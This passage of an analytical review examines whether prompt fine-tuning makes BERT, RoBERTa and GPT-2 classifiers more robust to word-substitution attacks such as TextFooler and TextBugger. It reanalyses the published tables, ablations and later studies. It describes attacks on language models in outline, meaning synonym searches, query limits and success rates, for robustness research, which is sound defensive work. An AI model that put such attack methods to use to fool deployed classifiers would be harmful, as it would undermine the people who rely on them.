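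They ran four attacks on 1,000 test texts and averaged the results over three training runs with different random seeds:

- TextFooler, the synonym search described earlier.
- TextBugger (2018), which considers only five near-synonyms per word, against TextFooler's 50. The original attack also alters letters, but they used only its word substitutions.
- BertAttack (2020), in which a BERT model proposes the replacements. It could query the model under attack at most 100 times per text.
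- The misspelling attack of Pruthi and colleagues, with at most 300 queries.

An attack could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item and 10% of those in an item from the other datasets. These caps greatly affect the absolute accuracy under attack. With the 10% cap, BERT kept 38.3% accuracy on the review sentences of SST-2, compared with the 11.5% that Jin and colleagues found on film reviews without a cap.

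### Accuracy under attack

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Adv." stands for adversarial training, in which the model also trains on inputs altered to mislead it.

| Model, dataset | Ordinary text: new head | Ordinary text: prompts | TextFooler: new head | TextFooler: new head + adv. | TextFooler: prompts | TextFooler: prompts + adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, BoolQ | 80.6 | 82.0 | 28.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 52.2 |
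| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.5 | 94.3 | 42.9 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| RoBERTa, DBPedia14 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 43.8 | 56.1 | 57.2 | 82.7 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 87.9 | 88.4 | 41.5 | 42.1 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| BERT, BoolQ | 71.1 | 71.4 | 21.8 | 29.8 | 31.1 | 43.1 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 47.7 |
| BERT, AG News | 93.7 | 93.7 | 37.5 | 44.3 | 46.3 | 53.7 |
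| GPT-2, BoolQ | 61.0 | 72.5 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| GPT-2, AG News | 93.7 | 93.8 | 27.6 | 39.6 | 31.4 | 44.0 |

The largest gain was for RoBERTa on BoolQ, where robust accuracy under TextFooler was 28.2% with a new head and 42.9% with prompts. Adding adversarial training to prompt tuning raised it to 52.2%, with ordinary accuracy still at 81.1%. TextFooler's attack success rate, the share of the model's correct answers that it overturned, was 65% with a new head, 48% with prompts, and 36% with prompts and adversarial training.

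On Raman and colleagues' three main datasets (BoolQ, SST-2 and AG News), prompts raised RoBERTa's robust accuracy by an average of 10.0 points under TextFooler, 9.1 under BertAttack, and 6.6 each under TextBugger and misspellings. The gain under misspellings means the benefit isn't limited to synonym attacks.

The paper's abstract gives an average gain of 8 points and appears to apply it to all five datasets and all three models. The average is 8 points for RoBERTa but 7.3 over all 36 comparisons. Raman and colleagues had already reported 8 points in an earlier version of the paper, which covered three datasets and no misspellings. The final version also gives two figures for RoBERTa's robust accuracy with prompts on BoolQ under TextBugger, 46.8% in one table and 49.8% in another. Neither problem changes the direction of any result, and accuracy usually varied between training runs by less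 than two points.

BERT's new head is much smaller than RoBERTa's, so we can make the rough check suggested earlier of whether BERT gains less from prompts. Across the three shared datasets, the average gain was 6.3 points for BERT and 8.1 for RoBERTa. Almost all of this difference came from BoolQ, where BERT gained 6.6 points and RoBERTa 11.3. The gains were nearly identical on SST-2 and less than a point apart on AG News. The number of random weights therefore can't be the main cause of the gain on those two datasets, although a small random head might hurt performance nearly as much as a large one. The models also differ in their pretraining, so this is weak evidence.

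GPT-2's results are the hardest to interpret. On BoolQ, prompts improved its robust accuracy under TextFooler by 8.5 points and its ordinary accuracy by 11.5. The prompt-tuned GPT-2 lost more points to the attack (43.8, against 40.8 with a new head), but its robust accuracy was higher because its ordinary accuracy was higher to begin with. It was still somewhat more robust by attack success rate, at 60% against 67%. On AG News, ordinary accuracy was equal, so the comparison is cleaner, but prompts improved robust accuracy by only 3.8 points under TextFooler and 2.8 under TextBugger.

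### Prompts against adversarial training

Raman and colleagues also compared prompt fine-tuning with methods designed to resist attack, all of which kept the new head. The simplest, single-step adversarial training, finds the small shift in the word vectors that would raise the error most, applies it, and trains the model on the result. FreeLB++ finds the shift in ten steps instead of one. InfoBERT, which they combined with FreeLB++, adds a penalty that suppresses noisy details in the representation. AMDA creates extra training examples by blending existing ones.

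Prompts without adversarial training did better than each of these methods in all 24 comparisons on RoBERTa and BERT (three datasets and four attacks for each model). The paper reports an average lead of 3.5 points, which matches the lead over InfoBERT on RoBERTa, but InfoBERT was not always the best competitor. Against the best defence in each comparison, prompts led by an average of 2.7 points on RoBERTa and 1.6 on BERT. The lead on RoBERTa was only 0.1 points for misspellings on SST-2. These leads are small, but the selection of models probably worked against prompts. The researchers chose the adversarially trained baselines by accuracy on adversarial validation texts, but they chose the prompt-tuned model by ordinary validation accuracy.

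GPT-2 on AG News is an exception, scoring 39.6% under TextFooler after single-step adversarial training with a new head, compared with 31.4% for prompts alone. The claim that prompts beat adversarial training therefore holds for the two masked-word models but not in general.

Prompts and adversarial training also worked well together. For RoBERTa on the three main datasets, single-step adversarial training added an average of 4.9 points to the model with a new head, and switching from a new head to prompts added 8.1. Doing both added 14.5, slightly more than the sum. The two methods therefore seem to act on different weaknesses, since the combined gain would probably have been smaller than the sum if they repaired the same one. The combination takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, according to the paper, while earlier defences took five to ten times as much.

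### Smaller training sets and equal ordinary accuracy

Prompts might improve robustness only because they teach the task better and more accurate classifiers are harder to fool. If so, neither the random-head nor the objective-mismatch hypothesis would be needed to explain the gain. To test this, Raman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on random samples of AG News and BoolQ, from 0.05% to 10% of the training data.

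Prompt fine-tuning needed far fewer labeled examples than head fine-tuning. With 60 AG News examples, head fine-tuning had trouble learning the task, while prompt fine-tuning worked well. With 200 BoolQ examples, head fine-tuning did no better than chance. On AG News, a model tuned with prompts on 5% of the data was about as robust as one tuned with a new head on all of it. These results fit the theoretical point that training starts with a smaller error to correct when the head is pretrained, but both hypotheses predict them.

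Models trained on different amounts of data have different ordinary accuracies, so the same runs can also be used to plot robust accuracy against ordinary accuracy for each method. On both datasets the curve for prompts was higher, meaning that when two models did equally well on ordinary text, the prompt-tuned one got more attacked texts right. Something about the way the model was tuned must therefore contribute to the difference in robustness, besides better learning of the task.

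However, matching the models this way means that the prompt-tuned model has usually trained on less data, since prompts need fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. It may be more robust just because less training left it closer to its pretrained state, whatever the form of the task. The full-data results for RoBERTa avoid this problem, because both methods used all the labels and ended within 1.4 points of each other on ordinary text. The two analyses make a fairly strong case that the combined changes cause the gain, but they can't show which of the changes are responsible. With a single template instead of four, only part of the gain on BoolQ remained.

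### Whether the attacked texts kept their answers

Robust accuracy counts every changed prediction as a failure, which is fair only if the attack left the right answer unchanged. To check whether it had, Raman and colleagues showed graduate students in machine learning 250 BoolQ items. TextFooler had altered 167 of them, fooling RoBERTa tuned with prompts and adversarial training. The other 83 were original. The students answered each question from the passage alone, rated their confidence, and said whether they thought someone had tampered with the text.

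They answered 85% of the original items correctly and 74% of the attacked ones. Their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. They judged 29% of the attacked items to be altered, but also 6% of the originals. With so few items, the 11-point fall in accuracy is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 1 to 21 points.

If the fall is real, some attacks had changed the correct answer or made the question unanswerable. To produce the fall, about 16% of the successful attacks would have to be invalid if every invalid attack reversed the right answer, or about 31% if the invalid attacks left people guessing. Raman and colleagues give a higher figure, 47%, for items that were easy to recognise as altered or had lost their original answer. But a good classifier should cope with clumsy wording when the meaning is still clear, so the lower estimates are more relevant to robust accuracy.

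They conclude that prompt fine-tuning is more robust than the main results suggest. That is probably true of its absolute accuracy, but it doesn't mean that its advantage over the new head is larger. The students saw no attacks on the model with a new head, and many more attacks succeeded against that model. If 16% of the successful attacks were invalid for both models, correcting for them would add about 8 points to the new head's 28.2% and about 5 to the 52.2% of prompts with adversarial training, which would shrink the gap from 24 points to about 20. But an attack may have to make more changes to fool a more robust model, in which case a larger share of the successful attacks on that model would be invalid. To settle this, people would have to judge attacks on both models.

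### Limits of the experiment

All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are all classification. Raman and colleagues explain that larger models were impractical because a single attack evaluation took about a day on one graphics processor. The attacks date from 2018 to 2020. They adapt to each model by querying it as they search, but their designers did not have averaged templates in mind, so an attacker who knew the templates might find weaknesses that these searches miss. BertAttack also had a tight limit on queries, which may be why it was much milder than TextFooler on every dataset.

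The two methods also differed in batch size. Both used the same learning rate and up to 20 passes over the data, but head fine-tuning processed 32 examples per update and prompt fine-tuning only 8. The prompt-tuned models therefore made four times as many updates in each pass, and each update was noisier. It is unclear how this affects the result. Noisier updates sometimes help a model generalise, but more updates at the same learning rate could move the pretrained features further, which should do harm if Kumar and colleagues are right. This confound would be easy to remove. The example commands in Raman and colleagues' released code appear to set the batch size to 8, and the instructions let users switch methods by changing only the method's name.

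### Replications and later use

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the main comparison. The released code could make one easier, but the trained models released with it cover only BoolQ.

Later studies of robustness have mostly asked other questions. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, attacked 20 widely used classifiers from Hugging Face's public collection, with an average success rate of 52.7%. Brittleness is therefore still common in widely used models, but the study compares models before and after further fine-tuning, not new heads with prompts. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, gives detailed results for seven methods under TextFooler and TextBugger, but not for prompt fine-tuning. The best of the seven raised accuracy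 under TextFooler on SST-2 from 6.6% to 41.6%. This can't be compared directly with the results for prompts, because the undefended model in the 2023 experiment started much higher, at 40.2%. But it does mean that prompt fine-tuning should now be compared with newer defences than those of 2023.

The closest reuse of the method is by Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent masked-word model with 395 million parameters, through its language-model head on seven full datasets, and compared it with the same model given a classification head. Average accuracy was 84.67% with the language-model head and 84.39% with the classification head. This agrees with the finding that prompts do not reduce ordinary accuracy, and extends it to a newer model. The comparison is not quite even, because the version with the language-model head had first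 trained on 20 million examples of other tasks. Clavié and colleagues ran no attacks, so it is unknown whether tuning through the language-model head would also make ModernBERT more robust.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, made a similar comparison without pretraining. They trained some networks from scratch to classify through a linear head and others to fill in masked words, including the label in the phrase "The label is ___". They then deleted random words or replaced them with random ones, and recorded what share of the words they had to change to lower each model's score by 10%. In 12-layer networks, they had to delete 51.1% of the words with the linear head but only 34.4% with mask-filling. For replaced words the figures were 32.2% and 31.1%. The linear head was also slightly ahead in both tests of 6-layer networks. Filling blanks evidently doesn't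 make a classifier robust by itself, which is what both hypotheses predict for a model with no pretraining to preserve. However, random noise is a much weaker test than an attack that searches for the most damaging word, and the mask-filling networks had to learn to predict all the words of the text as well as the label.

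## Which part of the gain comes from the head, the objective or averaging over prompts

Raman and colleagues trained variants of RoBERTa-base with only some of the features of prompt fine-tuning to find out which ones produce the gain. They attacked the variants with TextFooler and TextBugger on BoolQ and AG News, and concluded that both the pretrained head and the match with the pretraining task contribute.

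The paper's tables support only part of this claim. On BoolQ, most of the gain appears once the head has no randomly initialized dense layer, with or without a prompt. The rest appears when the model averages its predictions over several prompts, so the form of the task can explain very little of the gain.

### Four changes to the head

Four variants keep the pretrained network and the training labels but change RoBERTa's standard head, which consists of a random dense layer and a small random output layer:

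- ProjectCLS has no dense layer, so a random output layer reads the CLS vector directly.
- LP-FT also has only an output layer, which starts from a linear probe, here a logistic regression.
- DenseLPFT starts its output layer with the same regression weights, but has a random dense layer beneath it.
- CLSPrompt uses the pretrained language-model head, but applies it to the CLS vector instead of to a blank. The prediction is the candidate answer, such as "true" or "false", with the higher score.

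ProjectCLS removes a dense layer. The library includes this layer to imitate BERT's structure, according to a reply to *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*

The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

| Variant | Random layers in the head | BoolQ, TextFooler | BoolQ, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard head | dense and output | 28.2 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 61.8 |
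| DenseLPFT | dense | 33.9 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 64.5 |
| ProjectCLS | output | 37.4 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 65.2 |
| LP-FT | none | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 67.2 |
| CLSPrompt | none | 36.5 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 66.7 |
| One prompt | none | 35.9 to 38.5 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 67.3 |
| Four prompts, averaged | none | 42.9 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 68.7 |

These models have similar accuracy on ordinary inputs, from 80.6% to 82.4% on BoolQ and from 93.7% to 94.7% on AG News, so their differences in accuracy under attack don't come from some models having learned the task better.

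### Random weights and the dense layer

ProjectCLS beat the standard head by 9.2 and 7.3 points on BoolQ, and by 3.9 and 3.4 on AG News. Raman and colleagues report an average gain of about 8% for both ProjectCLS and CLSPrompt, which is right for BoolQ, but the average over the two datasets is about 6 points for each. They take the ProjectCLS result as evidence that fewer random weights make a model more robust. But ProjectCLS also lacks the nonlinear function that follows the dense layer in the standard head, so this comparison can't show that randomness is the problem.

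CLSPrompt gives better evidence. Its language-model head and the standard head both read the CLS vector through a dense layer of the same size, but CLSPrompt's dense weights come from pretraining. CLSPrompt was 4.4 to 8.3 points more robust than the standard head. The comparison isn't perfect, because the language-model head also uses a different nonlinear function and normalises its output. Still, a dense layer of this size evidently does no great harm if its weights are pretrained.

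ProjectCLS and LP-FT are a closer match because their heads have the same shape and differ only in whether the output layer starts out random or trained. Starting with a trained layer changed accuracy by +0.1 and +0.8 points on BoolQ, and by −0.2 and +2.0 points on AG News. The +2.0 is uncertain because ProjectCLS's score there varied by 3.3 points between training runs. A random output layer therefore seems to do little harm on its own.

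This fits poorly with the general form of the random-head hypothesis, which predicts damage whenever the head starts out wrong. One possible explanation is that the probed head LP-FT started from was not much better than a random one. Tomihari and Sato's linear probe did poorly on BoolQ, so the comparison may be a weak test of the hypothesis, at least on that dataset.

DenseLPFT is the most puzzling variant because it keeps more than 99% of the standard head's random parameters, yet beat the standard head in all four tests. The paper's text describes the advantage as "over 10%", but its table shows 5.7 and 4.3 points on BoolQ and 1.4 and 2.7 on AG News. DenseLPFT also did 2.3 to 3.8 points worse than LP-FT, which Raman and colleagues reasonably count as evidence that the random dense layer does harm.

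It is not obvious why DenseLPFT helps. Its regression weights were meant for the CLS vector, but they receive the output of a random layer that scrambles that vector, so its first predictions should be about as uninformative as a random head's. DenseLPFT may help because linear probing enlarges the weights. In Tomihari and Sato's measurements, features usually changed less when the head's weights were larger, but Raman and colleagues didn't measure the weights or the features. An easy test would be to multiply the standard head's random output weights by a constant and see whether robustness improves as much as it does with DenseLPFT.

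Batch size may also contribute to the gap between the standard head and the variants. The paper doesn't give the variants' batch size, but the command Raman and colleagues released for running them sets it to 8, the same as for prompts, while the standard head's is 32. If they used that setting for the paper, comparing the variants with each other or with prompts is fairer than comparing either with the standard head.

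### One prompt compared with four

On BoolQ, Raman and colleagues trained a separate model with each of their four templates and another with a nonsense template, "Ruby emerald ___". Under TextFooler, accuracy was 38.5% with "Answer to the question is ___", 38.1% with "The answer is ___", 36.8% with the nonsense template, 36.1% with a bare blank and 35.9% with "I think ___". The wording of the template therefore matters little after full fine-tuning. The five scores average 37.1%, the same average as the three heads without a random dense layer (ProjectCLS, LP-FT and CLSPrompt).

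The paper reports accuracies of 35.9%, 37.4%, 40.8% and 42.9% with one, two, three and four templates. The one-template figure comes from "I think ___", the weakest of the five templates, so the series somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging. Four templates beat the average single template by 5.8 points and the best one by 4.4. On AG News the accuracies were 48.6%, 50.8%, 48.4% and 51.4%, so three templates did slightly worse than one, although the paper describes a steady improvement with more templates.

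Raman and colleagues conclude that averaging isn't the fundamental reason for the gain, because a single template already does much better than the standard head. That is true, but a head without a random dense layer does about as well. Combining the paper's tables gives a breakdown of the whole gap that the paper itself doesn't include:

| Test | From the standard head to a head without a random dense layer | From that head to one prompt | From one prompt to four | Total |
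|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, TextFooler | +8.9 | 0.0 | +5.8 | +14.7 |
| BoolQ, TextBugger | +7.7 | −1.4 | +5.2 | +11.5 |
| AG News, TextFooler | +4.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 | +8.6 |
| AG News, TextBugger | +4.6 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +6.9 |

The figures for heads without a random dense layer are averages over the three variants. The one-prompt figure for BoolQ under TextFooler is an average over five templates, and the other one-prompt figures come from the single template the paper reports for each test. Averaged over all four tests, the first step accounts for 6.3 points, the second for 0.3 and the third for 3.8.

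These shares depend on the order of the steps. Using one prompt also removes the random dense layer, so a breakdown that started with the prompt would attribute the gain from removing that layer to the prompt. But on BoolQ, one prompt is no more robust than a head without the random dense layer, which suggests that matching the pretraining task adds no robustness of its own there.

On AG News, one prompt scored 1.4 to 2.1 points higher than each of the three heads under TextFooler. The objective could explain this lead, but the lead is small. Scores in this test varied by one or two points between training runs, and changing only the template moved the BoolQ score by 2.6 points. Under TextBugger, one prompt scored only 0.1 points higher than LP-FT on AG News.

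The comparison between one prompt and CLSPrompt comes closest to isolating the objective, because both use the pretrained language-model head and the same candidate answers. The prompt-tuned model fills a blank, as in pretraining, while CLSPrompt predicts from a position that never held a blank. Under TextFooler, filling the blank improved results by 0.6 points on BoolQ and 1.4 on AG News. Under TextBugger, it lowered them by 1.4 points on BoolQ and improved them by 0.6 on AG News. The average improvement is 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero with three training runs and 1,000 test texts.

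The paper gives two conflicting figures for four prompts on BoolQ under TextBugger, and the breakdown depends on which is correct. If the lower one, 46.8%, is correct, four prompts beat LP-FT by only 0.4 points, and averaging adds 2.2 points instead of 5.2. The higher figure is more consistent with the 49.5% for three templates. With either figure, one prompt does no better than a head without a random dense layer.

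### The authors' evidence for task alignment

Raman and colleagues tested the objective-mismatch hypothesis with a RoBERTa network that had no pretraining. They trained it on each task, once with the standard new head and once with a single prompt. Under TextFooler, the new head scored 14.8% on BoolQ and 13.4% on AG News, compared with 11.7% and 12.2% for the prompt. The prompt scored higher only on AG News under TextBugger, by 20.6% to 19.4%. They inferred from the loss of the prompt's advantage that alignment with the pretraining task is crucial.

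The result shows that the gain depends on pretraining, but not why, since both hypotheses predict it. The paper partly acknowledges this by saying that the two explanations don't conflict. The test does count against the idea that a template's extra words are enough to protect a classifier. AG News gives the better evidence because both models without pretraining learned the task well there, with about 90% ordinary accuracy. On BoolQ they reached only 67%, not far above the roughly 62% that always answering "true" would give.

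This control also used a single template, so it can't show whether averaging over prompts helps only when the model is pretrained. Training the same network with four templates would test this. If four templates helped without pretraining, their benefit could not come from preserving what the model had learned.

Raman and colleagues also replaced the class names used as candidate answers with unrelated words, "jack" and "john" for BoolQ and four such names for AG News. With four templates, this lowered robust accuracy under TextFooler from 42.9% to 42.1% on BoolQ and from 51.4% to 50.3% on AG News. Under TextBugger, it fell by 1.7 and 0.4 points respectively. Raman and colleagues describe all the differences as within 1%, which is slightly too low, but the effect is clearly small. The choice of words mattered much more in Gao and colleagues' experiments with 16 examples per class. A full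 training set evidently gives the model enough examples to learn almost any assignment of words to classes.

On BoolQ they also used empty slots, which are entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary that stand for no word. RoBERTa never learned to predict these entries during pretraining, so their rows in the head resemble those of a new output layer. Robust accuracy was 41.2%, only 1.7 points below the result with class names. The paper's appendix cites this loss in support of the random-head hypothesis, although the main text calls the choice of words irrelevant. The small loss is consistent with the comparison between ProjectCLS and LP-FT, since starting with an output layer that lacks useful weights did little harm in either case.

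Unrelated words and empty slots beat ProjectCLS, which scored 37.4%, by 4.7 and 3.8 points. Raman and colleagues attribute these leads to task alignment, because all three models have a similar number of weights to relearn in the output layer. But the models with unrelated words and empty slots averaged their predictions over four templates, while ProjectCLS made one prediction per text. With class names, averaging over four templates raised the score by 5.8 points over the average single template, which is more than either lead. To show that the objective caused the leads, they would have needed to test unrelated words or empty slots with one template, or ProjectCLS with four versions of each input.

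Giving each class several candidate answers helped a little more. For the class "false", the model could also answer "wrong", "incorrect" or "invalid", and the class received the highest of the four scores. With four templates, the extra answers raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 42.9% to 46.1% on BoolQ and from 51.4% to 54.0% on AG News. With one template on BoolQ, they added only 1.5 points. Neither hypothesis obviously predicts this gain, because the models compared all start with the same pretrained head and fill the same blanks.

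### BERT has no random dense layer but still gains

BERT's gains from prompts are hard to reconcile with this breakdown. Fine-tuning keeps BERT's pretrained dense layer, which *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) calls the pooler, so the standard BERT classifier is roughly equivalent to RoBERTa's standard head with pretrained dense weights.

For RoBERTa, four prompts beat the three heads without a random dense layer by an average of 4.1 points on BoolQ and AG News, and beat the standard head by 10.4. BERT gained 8.2 points over its own standard head on the same tests, when its gain should have been close to 4.1. On AG News under TextFooler, BERT gained 8.8 points and RoBERTa 8.6. This comparison, which the paper does not make, suggests that the breakdown for RoBERTa doesn't carry over to BERT.

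BERT's gain has several possible explanations. The next-sentence task that trained its pooler may be poor preparation for classifying topics or answering yes-or-no questions, so the layer could suit a new task badly even though it isn't random. Averaging over prompts or filling in a blank may also help BERT more than RoBERTa. Raman and colleagues ran their ablations only on RoBERTa, so BERT's gain can't be broken down in the same way. Testing two more BERT models would help a great deal in separating these explanations, one with a single template and one whose output layer reads the CLS vector without the pooler.

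The BERT results therefore weaken the case for the random dense layer as a general explanation, but they do little to strengthen the case for the objective. The BERT experiments also used prompts in sets of four, so the same uncertainty about averaging applies to every BERT result.

### Why averaging might help

*Mind Your Format* (2024) studies how templates affect models that learn from examples in their input. It treats averaging over templates as an ordinary ensemble and a form of test-time augmentation, which means making predictions from several altered versions of one input. Such averaging is a common way to improve robustness in machine learning, and it doesn't require the model to fill in blanks.

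A simple model shows how averaging over prompts could weaken a word-substitution attack. Suppose that a replacement word reduces the correct class's lead by *a* + *e*ⱼ when the language model uses template *j*, where *a* is the same for every template and *e*ⱼ is specific to template *j*. TextFooler searches for the most damaging replacement, so when it attacks a single template, it will tend to find words for which *e*ⱼ happens to be large.

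With four templates, the attack has to work against the average of *e*₁ to *e*₄. If these are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of their average is half that of each one alone, so the search finds fewer extreme cases. Averaging does not change the common part *a*. Because one network processes all four versions of the text, the four values will be correlated and the benefit will be smaller.

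The BoolQ results don't follow this model closely. It predicts that the second template should help most, cutting the variation by 29%, and that the third and fourth should help less. But two templates scored 37.4%, about the same as an average single template, and most of the gain came with the third and fourth. The choice of templates may explain this, or training with several templates may have changed the network itself.

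The number of templates seems to affect training as well as prediction. The example command from Raman and colleagues includes the settings "max mean" twice. These settings match the prediction rule, which takes the maximum over candidate answers and the mean over templates, and they probably appear twice because training uses the same rule. If so, a model with four templates would learn from four versions of each example, and a model with one template from only one.

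It is hard to predict whether training on several templates helps. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, a study of sensitivity to prompt wording, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found that different templates pushed 57–64% of the model's parameters in opposite directions. Batches that mix templates therefore force training to compromise between conflicting updates. Using one template per batch often matched or beat more elaborate methods. The study tested changes to the prompt, not synonym attacks on the text, but its results are a reason not to assume that four-template training is neutral.

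*Searching for an Effective Defender* shows that the benefit of an ensemble can vary widely. It tested defences that average a BERT classifier's scores over 100 randomly altered copies of each news item. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 19.1% for the undefended model, 31.8% with SAFER and 21.5% with RanMASK-5%, which hides 5% of the words. These are gains of 12.7 and 2.4 points, and the extra 2.8 to 5.8 points from averaging four templates under TextFooler lies between them. Li and colleagues credited the ensemble for the robustness of such defences, although the defences also change how the model is trained.

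Li and colleagues also compared averaged scores with majority votes. With voting, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 78.6% for SAFER and 68.6% for RanMASK-5%. They attributed much of the increase to the attack getting less useful feedback, because the share of votes often stays the same when a word changes. They recommended averaged scores for fair comparisons. Prompt fine-tuning uses averaged scores, so its gain is unlikely to be an artifact of weaker feedback to the attack.

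### The missing ensemble of heads

Nobody appears to have compared four averaged prompts with an ensemble of four heads. Putting four linear heads on the same CLS vector *h* wouldn't be enough for this comparison. If head *j* gives class *k* the score *w*ⱼₖ · *h*, the average of the four scores is *w̄*ₖ · *h*, where *w̄*ₖ is the average of the four weight vectors. The ensemble is therefore equivalent to a single linear head and gains nothing from averaging at prediction time.

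Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, identified a related problem, that heads trained on the same features tend to become very similar. Their defence gives the heads different structures and weights them differently for each input, partly at random. RoBERTa's average accuracy over three attacks and three datasets rose from 21% to 62%. But the defence deliberately disrupts an attack's search by changing the model during it, so the result doesn't show how a fixed average of heads would perform.

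Le and colleagues also tested plain ensembles of five whole models. For recurrent networks, an older type of language model, average accuracy under attack fell from 27% to 24%. For convolutional networks, accuracy under one synonym attack on clickbait headlines rose from 57% to 78%. They couldn't test this on BERT or RoBERTa because training several copies needed too much memory. An ensemble of heads might therefore help as much as averaging over the four prompts, or add almost nothing.

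The fairest comparison would give the same four versions of each text to a model with a new head. The model would use a single output layer to score the CLS vector from each version, and would average the four scores in both training and prediction. It would process the same added words and make as many passes as the prompt-tuned model, but it would not fill any blanks. Both models should also use the same batch size.

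On BoolQ under TextFooler, a score near 43% for this model would mean that averaging accounts for the rest of the gain and prompts have no special advantage. A score near 37% would mean that averaging helps only when the model fills blanks, which would be the first clear support for the objective-mismatch hypothesis in these experiments. AG News would need more training runs because the differences there are smaller.

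An easier check would be to attack the four-template BoolQ model that Raman and colleagues have released while it uses one template at a time. If its accuracy stayed near 43%, the gain would come from training on several templates, and if it fell to about 37%, the gain would come from averaging at prediction time.

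## Other attack studies: few-shot prompts, larger models and frozen models

The evidence that prompts make a classifier more robust is mixed outside Raman and colleagues' 2023 experiment. Other researchers have attacked prompt-tuned models trained on few examples, models with billions of parameters, and frozen models that keep their own language-model head. Several of these models were about as brittle as models with a new head, or more so. These studies all differ from the 2023 experiment in more than one way, so a different result doesn't necessarily contradict it.

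### Sixty-four examples per class

Nookala and colleagues worked with ALBERT-xxlarge, a masked-word model with 235 million parameters. They used six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. One was the film-review task SST-2, and the others ask about pairs of texts, for example whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models on 64 labelled examples per class in four ways:

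- Head fine-tuning.
- LM-BFF, the prompt method of Gao and colleagues, in a version that also adds a similar labelled example from each class to the input. It combines predictions made with different sets of added examples.
- PET, the prompt method of Schick and Schütze, here without unlabelled text. It trains a separate model on each of four prompts and combines their predictions.
- iPET, which runs PET in three rounds. The models from each round label extra text, from a pool of 500 unlabelled examples, for the next round to train on.

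For comparison, they also trained a model with a new head on all the data. The adversarial texts came from AdvGLUE, a ready-made collection that draws on 14 attack methods and includes examples written by people. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, gives the share of each model's lead over random guessing that remains on adversarial text, assuming guessing scores 44.4% on average (50% on the four two-class tasks and 33.3% on the two three-class ones).

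| Method | Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Relative drop | Lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head | 64 per class | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1% | 30% |
| LM-BFF | 64 per class | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9% | 19% |
| PET | 64 per class | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2% | 37% |
| iPET | 64 per class, plus unlabelled text | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1% | 38% |
| New head | all | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3% | 31% |

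With 64 training examples per class, LM-BFF beat the new head by 15.2 points on ordinary text but by only 0.4 points on adversarial text, where it did better on three tasks and worse on the other three. On SST-2, it was 8.4 points better on ordinary reviews and 2.1 points worse on adversarial ones. The pretrained head evidently helped the model learn the tasks from few examples, but gave it almost no advantage under attack. This result counts against both hypotheses, which predict that prompts should help.

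The new head trained on few examples had the smallest relative drop, but only because its accuracy was low to begin with. On RTE, a two-class task where guessing would score about 50%, it fell from 56.9% to 53.3%. Measured by lead over guessing, it was less robust than PET and iPET and about as robust as the new head trained on all the data, while LM-BFF was still the least robust.

### What PET adds

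PET scored 5.9 points higher than LM-BFF on adversarial text but 2.8 points lower on ordinary text, so its advantage can't come from learning the tasks better. Nookala and colleagues credit the ensemble of prompts, which fits the gain Raman and colleagues got from averaging over templates. PET's ensemble is stronger because it combines four separately trained networks, while Raman and colleagues made four passes through a single network.

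The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble, though. LM-BFF also put labelled examples in the input, trained for 1,000 steps instead of PET's 250, and used different candidate answers on some tasks. It combined several predictions as well, so combining predictions doesn't explain the difference by itself. The difference may come from the variety of PET's prompts or the separate training of its networks.

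Attacking each of PET's four networks separately would help distinguish between these explanations, but Nookala and colleagues don't report doing so. Their experiment, like the 2023 one, lacks an ensemble of models with new heads for comparison.

iPET scored only 0.9 points higher than PET on adversarial text. The paper lists unlabelled data as a separate source of robustness, but most of iPET's advantage over LM-BFF was already present in PET.

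PET's most impressive result is that, with 64 examples per class, it had higher adversarial accuracy on four of the six tasks than the new head trained on all the data. Its average over all six was lower mainly because of RTE, where it scored 54.0%, compared with 73.0% for the fully trained head. Over the other five tasks, PET averaged 57.9% and the fully trained head 56.6%.

AdvGLUE's fixed texts have an advantage over the automatic searches in the 2023 experiment because people checked that each altered text kept its label. Some automatic attacks produce invalid examples up to 90% of the time. But attackers prepared AdvGLUE's texts before any of the five models existed, so the texts don't target those models' specific weaknesses. A model that differs from the ones originally attacked may look more robust on AdvGLUE than it would under an attack that queries it directly.

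### New heads on larger models

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence on model size in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned six sizes of OPT, a family of next-word models, to classify long film reviews from IMDB. One version of each model had a new classification head, while the other answered a question about the review's sentiment with "positive" or "negative" through its language-model head.

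Their attack replaces words with near-synonyms, as TextFooler does, but also uses the model's gradients. It finds a word that strongly affects the error and picks the replacement that pushes the text's representation furthest in the harmful direction. It then repeats this on the altered text.

| Parameters | Ordinary accuracy: language-model head | Ordinary accuracy: new head | Attack success: language-model head | Attack success: new head |
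|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 86.2 | 90.7 | 23.0% | 31.5% |
| 350 million | 85.6 | 91.5 | 19.2% | 27.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 92.3 | 93.2 | 18.6% | 18.2% |
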